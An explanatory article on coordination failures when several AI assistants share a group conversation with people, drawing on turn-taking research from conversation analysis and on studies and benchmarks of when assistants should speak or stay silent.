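# Coordination failures when several AI assistants share a conversation with people

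## What does it mean for several AI assistants to share a conversation with people?

An AI assistant is a program built around a large language model, which has learned from a great deal of text how to continue the text it is given. Besides taking part in a conversation, an assistant may use tools to act outside it, for example to search a log, move a meeting or deploy a new version of some software. Most people know assistants from private, one-to-one conversations, but companies now also place them where groups already talk. In August 2026 the workplace chat service Slack opened channels in which a team can work on code with Claude, ChatGPT, Devin and Copilot, all from different makers, as Constantin reported in *Slack Code puts Claude and ChatGPT in the same channel* (2026).

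A shared thread is one conversation that several people and several assistants can read and post in. Coordination fails when their contributions fit together badly, even if each assistant has done its own job well. For example, three assistants may answer the same question in slightly different ways, all three may stay silent, or two may change the same setting in opposite directions. People in a group chat avoid much of this through turn-taking habits they learned as children, but assistants are designed to talk with one person at a time.

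### How an assistant runs

A language model does nothing between messages. Other software has to start it, and the event that does so is the trigger. From there a run usually goes like this:

1. A trigger arrives, most often a new message.
2. The software gathers the text that the model will work from, known as the context. It contains the conversation so far, standing instructions from the maker and from the assistant's owner (the person who set it up and can change or revoke its permissions), and sometimes notes from earlier conversations.
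3. The model generates an output. This is either a reply or a tool call, meaning a structured request that the software carries out, such as a database query.
4. After a tool call, the result goes back into the context and the model generates again, until it produces a reply or stops.

In a private chat, every message can trigger a reply because every message is for the assistant. In a group, somebody has to choose which messages trigger one. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, documents one set of choices for Claude Tag, a test version of its assistant for Slack. Claude replies to direct messages, to messages in threads it has already joined, and to other channel messages it judges worth a reply. A mention, which is an explicit tag such as @Claude, guarantees an answer.

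An assistant can also start work when nobody has addressed it. The owner of a shared agent can put it on a schedule, connect it to a Slack channel or let another program start it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*. Since September 2026, a change in a connected app can also start a task in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) give the example of a summary that ChatGPT prepares when new information arrives in a channel it monitors.

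An assistant can also run and post nothing. Claude looks at all the messages in a channel before it joins in unprompted, and "in most channels, on most messages, that means saying nothing", according to Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room*. People in the channel can't distinguish this silence from that of an assistant that never ran.

### What a design for one user leaves undecided

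AI assistants are usually designed around what *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls the single-user assumption, that information and authority belong together around one primary user. Chat templates, the layouts that mark where each piece of the context came from, also reflect this assumption, because the standard ones have a single "user" role for human input. If three people write, their messages can all arrive under that one label unless the software adds their names.

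*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) explains that training also assumes a single user. Developers first show a model many examples in which one user gives an instruction and the assistant responds. They then adjust the model with human feedback, which typically reduces people's preferences to one number, a reward for the model to maximise. Some formats add a "developer" role, but this does not distinguish between users. The resulting model has no explicit representation of who each user is, how to trade one user's goals against another's, or which information only some of them may see. It can infer a good deal of this from names in the text, but a system built for groups would have a record of it.

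With one user and one assistant the gap hardly matters, since the assistant replies, the assistant acts, and it does both for the user. In a group those three points come open, and a software team's incident thread shows how. An incident thread is the conversation a team starts when something has gone wrong in a service that customers are using. This one holds three people: Ana, the engineer on duty; Ben, a product manager; and Chloe, who works in customer support. It also holds three assistants, each from a different maker:

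- a deployment assistant, which can release a new version of the software or restore the previous one
- a monitoring assistant, which can query error rates and server logs
- a support assistant, which can read customers' complaints and draft answers to them.

Chloe writes: "Can someone check whether the 2 p.m. release broke uploads?"

Chloe's message is addressed to "someone", so it has no specific addressee (the participant to whom a message is directed). All three assistants have relevant information: the deployment assistant has the list of changes in the release, the monitoring assistant has the error rate since 2 p.m., and the support assistant has the complaints. Chloe may get three partial answers within seconds of each other if the message triggers all three assistants, or none if each leaves the question to a better-placed participant.

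**Who acts?** Some checks change the system. Querying the logs is harmless, but a deployment assistant could also check by restoring the old version for a few minutes to see whether uploads recover. If the monitoring assistant is measuring the error rate at that moment, the change will affect its measurements, and its report will mislead everyone who reads it.

**Whom should the assistant obey?** A principal is a person whose instructions an assistant should follow. Chloe has asked a question, but it is unclear whether she may give the deployment assistant tasks. Suppose Ana then asks for the old version back, while Ben writes that the release has to stay because a large customer is waiting for it. Both messages reach the assistant as user input, so it has to guess whom to follow unless someone has told it that Ana decides about releases during an incident.

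All of this is harder because the assistants come from different makers. A company can put a single program in charge of all the assistants in its own product. Ana's thread may have no such program, and each assistant may know nothing about the others except what they post.

### Three cases that are easy to confuse

Phrases such as "AI in group chats" and "multi-agent systems" cover at least three settings, and findings from one may not apply to the others.

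#### One assistant among many people

When only one assistant is in the conversation, no other AI system competes with it to answer or act, so the remaining questions are when it should speak and whom it should obey. Evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed tests with scored answers, and from products in use. For instance, *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) is a benchmark of how well an assistant times its contributions to a group chat.

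The review by Chen and colleagues belongs mostly here too. They narrowed 4,086 database records to 58 studies in which an assistant organised around one user came to involve other people. Sometimes those people used the assistant themselves, and sometimes it only picked up their speech or data. The reviewers included only studies that traced a risk from the assistant's operation to a consequence, and they excluded 65 papers at the last stage for not doing this. The collection is therefore useful for learning what can go wrong, but it cannot show how often. The reviewers also excluded studies in which assistants dealt only with one another.

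#### Many assistants serving one person

When only one person is in the conversation, the assistants have no conflict over whom to obey, but they still have to work out who replies and who acts. *From Dyads to Groups* (2026) compared users who described a distressing experience to one supportive assistant with users who did so in a group chat with two. The group chat prompt asked the model to return both assistants' messages every time, using "No Reply" for an assistant that had nothing to add. The two assistants could hardly collide, because one model wrote both messages in a single output with full knowledge of each. The assistants in Ana's thread lack that knowledge of each other's messages.

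*M2HRI* (2026), a related study of conversation with several robots, compared exchanges with and without a mechanism that coordinated which robot took part. Ratings were higher with coordination on all three measures: how well the conversation flowed, whether the appropriate robot responded, and whether the robots avoided talking over one another. However, the statistical tests rest on only 15 paired ratings, and the estimated gain in flow ranges widely, from 0.73 to 2.34 points. The ratings also measure how orderly the conversation seemed and don't show whether a job got done.

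#### Many assistants among many people

This is the incident thread, where all three points are open together. In the closest experiment, *Worse Together*, Paliskara and Namchittai (2026) tested five leading models on 77 scenarios in which people's assistants draw on something shared. The four environments involve a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, and a cutoff for getting code into a release. The researchers compared teams, in which each user has their own assistant, with a coordinator, a single assistant that serves every user. The teams produced worse outcomes for the group in all four environments. When the assistants had no channel to communicate, the teams collapsed completely in two of the environments. Adding a channel narrowed the gap with the coordinator but didn't close it.

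So assistants can fail to coordinate even when they can talk. The channel in these scenarios connects the assistants to each other, whereas in the incident thread Ana, Ben and Chloe also read the messages and can interrupt. An interruption might rescue a failing exchange or give the assistants another instruction to disagree about.

Much of the research on groups of assistants involves no people. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), which studies the overhead of coordination in teams of language models, tested commercial models on computer-generated puzzles, without human subjects. Such puzzles have clear right answers, so a researcher can see where the cooperation broke down. But they don't show whether Ana would have noticed the breakdown in time, or whether Chloe had the standing to ask for the work.

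Even good evidence about a single assistant doesn't automatically apply to a thread with several. If each of the three assistants correctly judges that its own answer would help Chloe, she still gets three answers, and scoring each assistant separately would show no error.

### What happened when OpenAI tried it

OpenAI began testing group chats in ChatGPT on 13 November 2025 in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. A week later it announced that it would extend them to all logged-in users of its free and personal paid plans worldwide. Up to twenty people could use a link to join a conversation with a single assistant, ChatGPT. The model follows the conversation and "decides when to respond and when to stay quiet", according to OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025). Anyone who wanted an answer could mention ChatGPT by name.

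The product dealt with some of the gaps in the one-user design by limiting what the assistant knew. ChatGPT did not use anyone's personal memory in a group chat or form new memories there. The product hid other gaps without fixing them. Each reply counted towards the usage limit of the person ChatGPT was responding to, and that person's plan also affected which model answered. The software therefore had to assign every reply to one person, even when the question came from the whole group.

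It was unclear at the time whether people wanted an assistant in their group chats. During the pilot, Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* reported that most users so far preferred to talk to AI one to one, and that there was concern about bots interrupting or helping too eagerly. In favour of shared assistants, the article quoted David Petrou, founder of Continua, which adds an assistant to existing group chats. He described friends who each consult ChatGPT in private and then return with its answers, "almost like dueling ChatGPT responses". A shared assistant would give them one answer to discuss.

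OpenAI began retiring group chats in ChatGPT on 9 July 2026, when users could no longer create or join them. Existing chats became read-only in the UK, but people elsewhere could keep posting for the time being. OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* explains that the feature was a pilot, that the company is "simplifying the experience", and that it will apply what it learned to collaborative features that can serve more people. The announcement does not attribute the retirement to the assistant's judgement about when to speak, so the retirement is poor evidence of whether that judgement was good or bad.

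On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Space, part of what its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) describes as a "shared surface where humans and agents can collaborate". Space stores files and Pages, which are documents that several people can edit at the same time. People share this material and the comments on it, but each person uses their own ChatGPT. OpenAI notes that sharing a Page does not expose anyone's private chats or memory, though everyone who can view the Page can see anything that someone adds to it.

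Users can comment in Space to request a specific edit or to hand work to ChatGPT or a "dot" (Keverenge, *ChatGPT’s new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs*, 2026). Dots are personal agents that keep working towards a goal after their user has left. A user can reach the same dot from Slack or Microsoft Teams, and it asks for approval before sensitive actions (Keverenge, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, 2026). Space opened to OpenAI's more expensive plans and was reaching the cheaper Plus plan by 20 November (Bonifacic, *OpenAI brings its collaborative Space hubs to Plus users*, 2026).

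With Space, OpenAI has gone from putting one assistant in a group of people to putting many there. All of them are OpenAI's own, and they share a document more than a conversation. If Ana, Ben and Chloe wrote up their incident on a Page, each would have a ChatGPT to instruct, and it would be fairly clear whose instructions each one was following. But Ana's could still be cutting a paragraph about the failed uploads while Chloe's was expanding it for customers.

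## How do people decide who speaks next, and why do assistants break the pattern?

If Chloe asked her question aloud in a room with Ana and Ben, one of them would probably answer within a second or so and the other would let them, without anyone having to organise it. Conversation analysis, a branch of sociology that works from recordings of real talk, studies how people do this. Its basic premise, as Frobenius and Gerhardt (2017) describe it, is that people observably follow a social order when they interact, so a researcher can describe that order.

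The standard account of turn-taking is Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson's *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974). They studied audio recordings of ordinary conversations between people and set out to explain why, nearly always, only one person talks at a time. They also wanted to explain how speakers change with little silence or overlap when nobody has fixed in advance who will speak, in what order or for how long.

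### The rules for taking turns

In this account, people build their turns out of units, which may be a sentence, a clause, a phrase or a single word. Listeners can tell from early in a unit roughly where it will end. The end of each unit is a point at which the speaker may change, and three rules apply there in order:

1. If the current speaker has selected someone to speak next, that person has the right and the obligation to do so, and nobody else has.
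2. If the current speaker has selected nobody, anyone may start, and the first to start gets the turn.
3. If nobody else starts, the current speaker may go on.

If the current speaker does go on, the same options return at the end of the next unit.

Without this order, Chloe could select Ana while Ben selected himself, and there would be two next speakers. The order also affects how people build their sentences. If Chloe wants Ana to answer, she has to make that clear before her first sentence ends, because after that Ben may start.

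Chloe asked whether "someone" could check the release, which selects nobody, so the first rule doesn't apply. In a room, the second rule would then determine who speaks. Ana says "I'll look", and Ben hears her and keeps quiet. If neither of them speaks, the third rule lets Chloe continue, perhaps with "Ana, could you?", which selects Ana. Sacks and colleagues treat this kind of follow-up as a built-in remedy for a failed change of speaker.

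A speaker can also select someone without naming them. When two couples are talking and one person suggests going to the movies, the others hear the invitation as addressed to the other couple, not the speaker's spouse. Chloe's question might select Ana in the same way, since Ana is the engineer on duty, but this works only for participants who know that and see why it matters.

The rules don't guarantee a single answer either. In one of the 1974 transcripts, Jim asks a group whether any of them has read a certain story. Ken says he has, and Roger adds "Mm hmm". This isn't a coordination failure, because the second answer is very short and Jim learns something from it.

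In a conversation between two people, the listener can let an opening pass and still be sure of getting the next turn. With three or more people, somebody else may take the opening, so anyone with something to say has to start at the first opportunity. Speakers know this and tend to keep their turns short. The turn-taking rules also give people a reason to listen besides politeness, since anyone who might want to speak has to follow each turn to find out whether it selects them or somebody else.

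### Questions, answers and repair

The turn-taking rules determine who speaks but not what they should say. Much of that depends on paired actions, which conversation analysts call adjacency pairs, such as a question and its answer, a greeting and a greeting in return, or an invitation and its acceptance or refusal. The first part of a pair calls for a particular kind of second part next. People select the next speaker mainly by adding a name or a glance to a first part, as in "Ana, did the release break uploads?"

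Using someone's name isn't enough to select them as the next speaker. When Ana answers Chloe's question, she is addressing Chloe, but Ben can comment next. Paired turns, such as a question and its answer, also affect how people interpret silence. People hear silence after a question to Ana as her pause before answering, whereas the same silence after a remark that selects nobody may just be a lapse in the conversation.

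An answer shows the questioner how the other person understood the question. If Ana replies "Version 4.2", Chloe can see that Ana thought the question was about which release went out, and can correct the misunderstanding in her next turn. Such a correction is an example of repair, the term for how people deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. Most repair happens within the turn that contains the trouble, because speakers catch their own slips. Other people normally wait until the turn has ended, and even then they often only point to the trouble, perhaps by asking "Which release?", and leave the speaker to fix it. Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson later called this pattern a preference for self-correction.

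Repair, such as a question about what was just said, depends heavily on position. A one-word question such as "Where?" selects the previous speaker to speak next, without a name or a glance, because it comes straight after that person's turn. Someone who starts late with such a question can often take the turn from someone who started earlier with something else.

The psychologist Herbert Clark made this kind of checking central to a theory of conversation. People rely on common ground, the knowledge they share and know that they share. In Clark's account, what someone says joins the common ground only after the listener has given some evidence of understanding it, such as a nod, an "mm hm" or an answer that fits, and both sides believe it has been understood well enough for their purposes. They try to reach that point with as little joint effort as possible. By this standard, Chloe has not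 fully asked her question until somebody shows that they have taken it up.

A group also contains different kinds of listener. The sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished participants the speaker is addressing from those who are entitled to take part but aren't being addressed at that moment. Both differ from people who merely overhear. When Chloe asks Ana a question, Ben is an unaddressed participant. He should let Ana answer, but the others can expect him to have heard the question and may rely on that ten minutes later. An assistant in a shared thread also needs to be able to take this role, treating a message as something it should know about but not answer.

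### How fast people do this

Stivers, Enfield and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, measured the gap between turns in ten languages, some spoken in small indigenous communities and others by many millions of people. According to Scientific American's *Universal Social Rules Underlie Languages*, the researchers had spent years filming everyday life at sites on five continents, and each of the ten team members extracted 350 sequences from their recordings. They used yes-or-no questions for the comparison and counted a nod as a response.

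On average, responses began 208 milliseconds after the question ended. According to the summary of the study in *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, Japanese speakers were the fastest, at about 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers the slowest, at about 469. Speakers of all ten languages avoided talking over each other and kept silences short.

Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2022), in *From text to talk*, later found much the same pattern in 24 languages. They analyzed 674,223 changes of speaker from stretches of talk between two people, including every kind of turn, not just answers to questions. The mean gap was 59 milliseconds, and 46% of the time the next speaker began slightly before the previous one finished.

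These gaps are too short for people to wait for silence and then think of something to say. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) reports that preparing even a single word takes about 600 milliseconds. So people must plan their reply while the other person is still talking and predict when that person will stop.

*Expanded transition spaces*, a study of the Australian language Garrwa, cites an average of 0.75 seconds between question and answer, about 50% longer than the longest average among the ten languages. That figure is based on 62 exchanges, and the study advises caution in comparing it with the others.

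Some researchers doubt that people aim for one speaker at a time. Heldner and Edlund found that about 40% of speaker changes in their recordings involved overlap and that fewer than 1% had practically no gap or overlap. Levinson and Torreira reply that people don't notice a gap or overlap shorter than about 120 milliseconds, and that the length of overlaps matters. They analysed 348 two-person telephone conversations in English, totalling about 38 hours. Overlap occurred at 30% of speaker changes but took up only 3.8% of the recorded time, and at speaker changes it most commonly lasted about a tenth of a second. Of the 200 overlaps they examined closely, 73% involved a brief acknowledgement such as "yeah", which isn't an attempt to take the turn.

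The reply seems right on the point that matters for groups. People do start speaking at the same time, but they hear the overlap and one of them soon stops. The rule that the first to start gets the turn works because everyone who might compete for the turn can hear someone start.

Silence is informative for a similar reason. Gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before answers that go against what the question invited, such as refusals. In a telephone call quoted by Levinson and Torreira, the caller asks whether the other person will be in the office on Monday, hears nothing for two seconds, and then supplies the answer, "Probably not."

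### What typed chat changes

In most chat services, a message appears only when its author sends it, and the server posts messages in the order it receives them. Nobody appears to interrupt, because the transcript doesn't show who was writing when. Ben may start a long reply to Chloe, and Ana may start a short one ten seconds later and finish before him. The next turn goes to whoever sends first rather than whoever starts first, which favours short messages and fast typists.

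Herring (1999), in *Interactional coherence in CMC*, surveyed research on whether text-only conversation over computers holds together from one message to the next (CMC stands for computer-mediated communication). The survey showed a high degree of three things:

- Disrupted adjacency, where other messages come between a question and its answer.
- Overlapping exchanges, where several conversations run through the same stream of messages.
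- Topic decay, where the talk moves quickly away from its subject.

A message can seem to mean something different when other messages separate it from the one it responds to. Suppose Chloe asks whether the release broke uploads, Ben asks whether to tell the large customer today, and then Ana's reply to Chloe, "Yes," arrives. Ben may well read it as permission to tell the customer. A question like "Where?" can be misread in the same way, because its meaning depends on coming right after the message it is about.

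Overlapping exchanges happen in speech as well. A conversation among four or more people can split in two, and Sacks and colleagues give a transcript in which one pair discusses a hearing aid while another discusses salami. But people in a room can turn towards their partner and lower their voices, whereas in a thread the messages from both conversations appear in a single column.

Writers also get no feedback while they compose. A speaker who sees a puzzled face can rephrase mid-sentence, but someone typing learns that a message was confusing only after sending it. If no reply comes, they have to guess whether the other person is writing, has left the desk or never received the message.

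Still, chat was growing in popularity, and Herring set out to explain why, given how incoherent it was. One reason is that users adapt. Chat services have since added tools that partly replace voice and gaze. A mention shows who a question is for, a quoted reply shows which message it answers, a typing indicator shows that somebody has started writing, and a thumbs-up can serve as the "mm hm". Some of these help only if people use them, and the typing indicator doesn't show what the person is writing.

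Another remedy is to put somebody in charge. *Pedagogical Implications of Synchronous Computer Chat* (Herring, 1999) compared 1,878 messages from three sessions of an online pharmacology class and three sessions of a social chat group. The class sessions had a teacher and four or five students, and the social sessions averaged seven participants. More than three-quarters of the class messages kept strictly to the topic, compared with about half of the social messages. Herring also scored how far each message strayed from what came before, and on average the social messages strayed about four times as far.

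The class stayed on topic more, but its participants were less equal. The teacher asked most of the questions, gave almost all the instructions, usually had the last word in an exchange, and kept returning the discussion to the lesson plan. The comparison is small, and the groups also differed in purpose. People who log on to joke with each other have little reason to stay on topic, so the figures don't show how much of the difference came from having a teacher.

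### What assistants change

None of these studies included an AI assistant, so what follows applies their findings to the way assistants run. Some of the problems occur in any typed chat, but assistants remove several things that help people cope with them.

Assistants compose their replies at the same time, and nobody can see them doing it. When Chloe asks a question in a shared thread, it reaches the deployment, monitoring and support assistants almost at once. If it triggers all three, each model works from a context that contains the question and no answers. A person halfway through typing a reply may see a colleague's answer appear and delete her own. An assistant can do this only if its software checks the thread again before posting, and even then another message may arrive just after the check. A "first to start" rule can't settle who speaks if nobody can perceive a start, and a "first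 to send" rule only determines which answer Chloe reads first, because the other two still arrive.

**Assistants lose almost nothing by speaking.** Sacks and colleagues compare turn-taking to an economy, in which people value turns and seek or avoid them. For Ben, answering Chloe means stopping other work, typing, and perhaps being wrong in front of colleagues, so he has good reason to leave it to somebody better informed. An assistant loses no working time by replying and has no standing among colleagues to protect. Its owner may pay for the run, but in many systems the run has already happened by the time the assistant either posts or stays silent.

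Sacks and colleagues quote the social psychologist Robert Bales, who remarks that a speaker in a small group takes time and attention from every other member. Readers of a text conversation lose a little less, because they can skim. But they can't cut in after the first sentence, which removes the pressure that keeps spoken turns short in a group. An assistant that can write six paragraphs in a few seconds will do so unless its instructions or training prevent it.

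**Their silence doesn't show whether they have read the message.** In a room, Chloe can usually assume that Ben heard her, and if he hesitates she can guess why. In the thread, the monitoring assistant may be silent because it never ran, had nothing to add, is still querying the logs, or ran a query that failed. A two-second delay suggested reluctance on the telephone, but a twenty-second delay here doesn't, because the assistant may just be searching large logs.

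This also weakens common ground. People have to follow the conversation to know when their turn comes, so Ana can expect Ben to know what she said five minutes ago. An assistant that runs only when mentioned may have missed everything said to others, depending on how much of the earlier conversation its software adds to the context. If Ana writes "The 2 p.m. release is fine, look at the storage service" and later asks the monitoring assistant to "check it", the assistant may not know that "it" means the storage service.

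Repairing errors and misunderstandings also gets harder. Suppose all three assistants answer Chloe and she writes, "No, I meant on mobile." In speech, her correction would apply to the turn just before it. Here it could apply to the last answer or to all of them, and if each assistant treats it as addressed to itself, Chloe gets three new answers. The assistants may also correct one another. If one posts a correction as soon as it detects an error in another's message, the other has no time to correct itself, and people have to sort out two conflicting messages.

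### Should a model of speech be the standard for machines in text?

The 1974 rules describe people talking, so they may not apply here, where both the speakers and the medium are different. Sacks and colleagues limited the rules to conversation, noting that debates fix the order of turns in advance and that meetings give a chairperson the right to speak first and after every other speaker. *Navigating Turn-Taking and Conversational Repair in an Online Synchronous Course* (2017) reports that Suggs, Dennen and Myers (2013) found that the rules held for the audio part of an online class but not for its text chat.

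Messages posted at the same time are still readable, whereas people who speak at once may be impossible to understand. Sometimes the group also wants several answers. Herring recommends unstructured chat for generating ideas, because the lack of order leaves room for creative thinking, and leader-directed chat for tasks in which ideas have to build on one another. If Chloe had asked for possible causes of the upload failures, three independent answers could have been better than one.

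So parts of the turn-taking model don't apply to chat assistants. They don't need to aim for a gap of 200 milliseconds, and slight overlap isn't a fault. The rule that the first to start gets the turn doesn't work either, because it depends on everyone hearing the start. Shared threads need a different rule, such as having a moderator choose the next speaker.

The parts of turn-taking that carry over to text don't depend on sound. People can still select the next speaker, and a mention arguably does this more clearly than a glance. As in the original rule, the assistant that Chloe mentions should answer and the others should leave the question to it. A question still needs an answer however many messages come in between, so somebody has to notice if none arrives. People also still need to see how others have understood them and be able to correct any misunderstanding. If an assistant posts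 "Checking the error rate since 2 p.m.", Chloe can see that it has taken up her question and can object if she wanted something else.

The limit of one speaker at a time still applies, though less strictly. People no longer need it to hear what is said, but it limits the demands on their attention, and how much that matters depends on what they are doing. Three long answers to Chloe's question might be tolerable on a quiet afternoon. During an incident, Ana has to read all three to find out whether they agree, while customers still can't upload their files.

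## Can an assistant tell when to speak and when to stay silent?

Suppose the monitoring assistant were the only assistant in Ana's thread. After every message it would still have to post or stay silent, as ChatGPT did in its group chats. Mao, Ting and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-User Chat Assistant (MUCA)*, an early design for group discussions, separated what to say from when to respond and whom to answer. The choice between speaking and silence depends on four questions:

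1. Is the message for the assistant, for somebody else or for anyone?
2. Does the assistant have something useful to add?
3. Has somebody already said it?
4. Is this the moment to say it, or would a later one be better?

Timing needs its own question because a fact can be relevant long before anybody needs it. Suppose the monitoring assistant has a record of a similar fault in March that took three hours to clear. This is relevant as soon as Chloe mentions uploads, but at that point Ana is looking for the cause. Ben will need the three-hour figure twenty messages later, when he starts writing to the large customer.

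### Working out who is being addressed

When a message has no mention, software has to infer the addressee from the text, a task called addressee recognition. *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a closely related skill, predicting who will speak next from the last five messages. It used logs of group chats between people, with no assistant present. About 95% of the messages were open to everyone, and the rest addressed one person. GPT-4o was right 69.7% of the time when the latest message addressed somebody, but only 12.1% of the time when it was open to all, slightly below the 12.7% expected from random guessing.

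The researchers then trained an older model, GPT-3.5, to answer "anyone" whenever a message was open. It got 85.3% of the open messages right and 76.5% of the addressed ones. Current models would probably do better, but an open question doesn't determine who will answer it, which limits what any model can predict from it. If the monitoring assistant recognises that Chloe's question is open, it knows that it may answer but still has to decide whether it should.

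In the studies Chen and colleagues reviewed, assistants misidentified both speakers and addressees, and they replied to remarks people meant for each other. Some credited a statement to the wrong person or merged several people's beliefs. In Ana's thread, such an assistant might mistake Ben's message for Ana's and tell Chloe that Ana wants the release to stay.

Many spoken assistants treat a pause as their cue to speak, which works with one person. In a group, the speaker may have paused to think, or the pause may be an opening for someone else, so these assistants interrupted conversations between people. Some also mistook a nearby speaker for their user and changed a request in progress based on what that person said.

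### Checking whether somebody has already said it

Oh, Hiraki and colleagues (2026), in *Jarvis*, built a spoken assistant that joins Zoom meetings and checks whether the group still needs its help. The group gives Jarvis a document beforehand, such as a research paper, and Jarvis speaks up when people miss or misstate a fact in it. This narrows "something useful to add" to something that a program can check. Jarvis handles each turn in four steps:

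1. A language model, the monitor, classifies the state of the discussion. If a fact is missing or wrong, the monitor names the point at issue and the sentences in the document that settle it.
2. A second check looks for signs that the participants have since stated the correct fact themselves. Ordinary code then confirms that the fact really appears in the last three turns.
3. A gate counts how often the monitor has detected the same unresolved problem. By default it opens at the second detection, which gives people a chance to correct themselves.
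4. If the gate opens, a model writes a short answer based on specific sentences in the document. If it can't cite any, Jarvis stays silent.

The waiting period imitates human conversation, in which people tend to let speakers correct themselves. To test it, the researchers generated discussions of 180 research papers and planted 4,320 events in them. Jarvis stayed silent in 97% of the cases that the simulated speakers resolved themselves, and spoke up for 91% of unanswered questions and 77% of uncorrected errors. When the researchers removed both the check for corrections and the gate, Jarvis stayed silent for only 16% of the errors that speakers went on to correct, and in 80% of cases it spoke before the correction came.

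However, waiting can also make an assistant miss errors. Jarvis let 166 planted errors pass, 44 of them because the gate required a second detection that never came.

In real meetings, Jarvis repeated things more often than these figures suggest. The researchers ran 14 sessions with 23 participants, in which Jarvis decided to intervene 164 times. All but one of these interventions were at least partly correct, but 21 repeated a fact that somebody had already stated. In 11 cases, Jarvis was repeating itself. In the other 10, a participant supplied the fact after Jarvis had decided to speak but before it did.

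Nearly all of those 10 cases happened while Jarvis had its hand raised on Zoom, a mode in which it speaks only after someone gives permission. The median wait was 6.5 seconds, but a tenth of the waits lasted more than 50 seconds. Jarvis showed its pending answer on screen while it waited, and participants sometimes read it and said the fact first, so the group got the answer without Jarvis taking a turn.

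Ten participants preferred the raised hand, five preferred an assistant that speaks directly, and eight said it depends. Everyone had tried the direct version first, so the order may have influenced their answers.

### Choosing the moment

PITCH, the benchmark in *When Should AI Chime In?*, provides the most detailed evidence on timing. It supplies the message and tests only the decision about when, if ever, the assistant should post it.

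The researchers recruited 89 people, who chatted by text in groups of two to four for 15 to 25 minutes, with no assistant present. In 14 of the 35 conversations they planned a trip or an event, and in the other 21 they discussed a research question. The participants then reread their own conversations and, with search and AI drafting tools, wrote 384 candidate messages that an assistant could usefully have contributed.

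For each message, members of the group marked the ideal turn and the range of acceptable turns, or said that the message should not appear at all. They could revise their choices after seeing everyone else's. PITCH contains 1,091 of these judgments.

The researchers tested 15 models in 28 configurations, under three conditions:

- **Whole transcript:** the model reads the entire conversation and picks one turn.
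- **Live:** the conversation appears one turn at a time, and after each turn the model says whether to post the message now. The first "yes" is final.
- **Live with a delay:** the model can see five turns further ahead before it decides about a position.

| Who placed the message | Matched a participant's ideal turn | Fell within a participant's acceptable range |
|---|---|---|
| Models, whole transcript | 57.8% | 92.7% |
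| Models, live with a delay | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Outside people, live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random choice of turn | 3.7% | 25.5% |

Models can usually find a suitable place to post when they have the whole conversation, but in the live condition they post too early. Of their live placements, 46.4% came before any participant's acceptable range had begun, and only 1.0% came after every range had ended. On average, models posted 27% of the way through a conversation, whereas participants' ideal turns averaged 49%.

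Part of the drop comes from missing information, since a live model doesn't have the later turns that would show whether the group returns to the subject of hotels in ten minutes. But adding five later turns raised accuracy by only 3.4 points, so a short look ahead isn't enough to reverse the drop.

Live decisions also give a model many more chances to go wrong. With the whole transcript, it compares all the turns and chooses once. Live, it has to decide against posting at every turn until the acceptable range begins, and posting once too early ends the attempt. Suppose, for illustration, that a model wrongly decides to post at 3% of turns and the acceptable range begins after 20 turns. If the errors are independent, the model will post too early in about 46% of conversations (1 − 0.97²⁰), even though it is right at nearly every turn.

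The models' written reasoning suggests that they often confused relevance with timing. The researchers used another model to classify the reasons for posting. Of these, 92.8% were that the message fitted the current point in the conversation, 7.0% were that the moment was right, and 0.14% involved explicitly weighing whether to wait. If the monitoring assistant reasoned in the most common way, it would post the March figure as soon as Chloe mentioned uploads.

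The 0.14% covers only the moments at which a model answered "yes", so it would exclude cases where a model considered waiting and then waited. The prompt also included a statement that the models held information that could help the group, which may have made them more likely to speak.

The live task is hard for people too. The researchers paid outsiders to read the conversations turn by turn, with a bonus for placing messages within an acceptable range. These readers matched an ideal turn 23.7% of the time and spoke too early 39.7% of the time. Their match rate was better than the average model's but worse than the 32.8% reached by the best configuration, Gemini 3.6 Flash with extended reasoning. PITCH does not report how well the original participants would have done live.

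Even people who had been in the same conversation chose the same ideal turn for only 30% of the messages. The median distance between the earliest and latest choice was two turns, but for a tenth of the messages it was 19 turns or more. After discussion, a participant's ideal turn matched another member's 40.6% of the time and fell within the other member's acceptable range 76.1% of the time.

Some of this disagreement arises because a message can fit well in two places. One message suggested a snack, and it would have fitted both when the group first mentioned food and when it returned to the subject much later. It is therefore fairer to test whether a model places a message within the acceptable range than whether it picks the ideal turn. On average, 34.5% of the group found a live model's placement acceptable, less than half the share who accepted a participant's own choice.

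### Speaking as often as people do

An assistant could also avoid talking too much by copying how often people talk. *Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025) tested this in 21 text-based games of Mafia, in which players discuss who belongs to a secret team and vote out suspects. Each game had one assistant among 6 to 11 people.

The assistant used one language model call, the scheduler, to decide whether to send a message, and a second call to write it. The scheduler's prompt encouraged the assistant to talk more if it had sent less than an equal share of the messages, and told it to listen if it had sent more. The assistant also waited about one second per word before posting, to imitate typing.

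The assistant sent 4.28 messages per daytime round, close to the 4.54 sent by a human player, and the gaps between messages were similar. Players rated its timing 3.19 out of 5. After the games, 59.6% of players correctly identified the assistant, though guessing would have succeeded only about one time in seven. Eckhaus and colleagues still treat this result as a sign that it blended in. The content of its messages may have given it away, since they were more than twice as long as other players'.

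Speaking about as often as people do suits the game Mafia, where both silence and constant talk look suspicious, but it wouldn't suit the monitoring assistant, which may have nothing to add for an hour and then need to post three times in five minutes.

### A separate judge, or private reasoning

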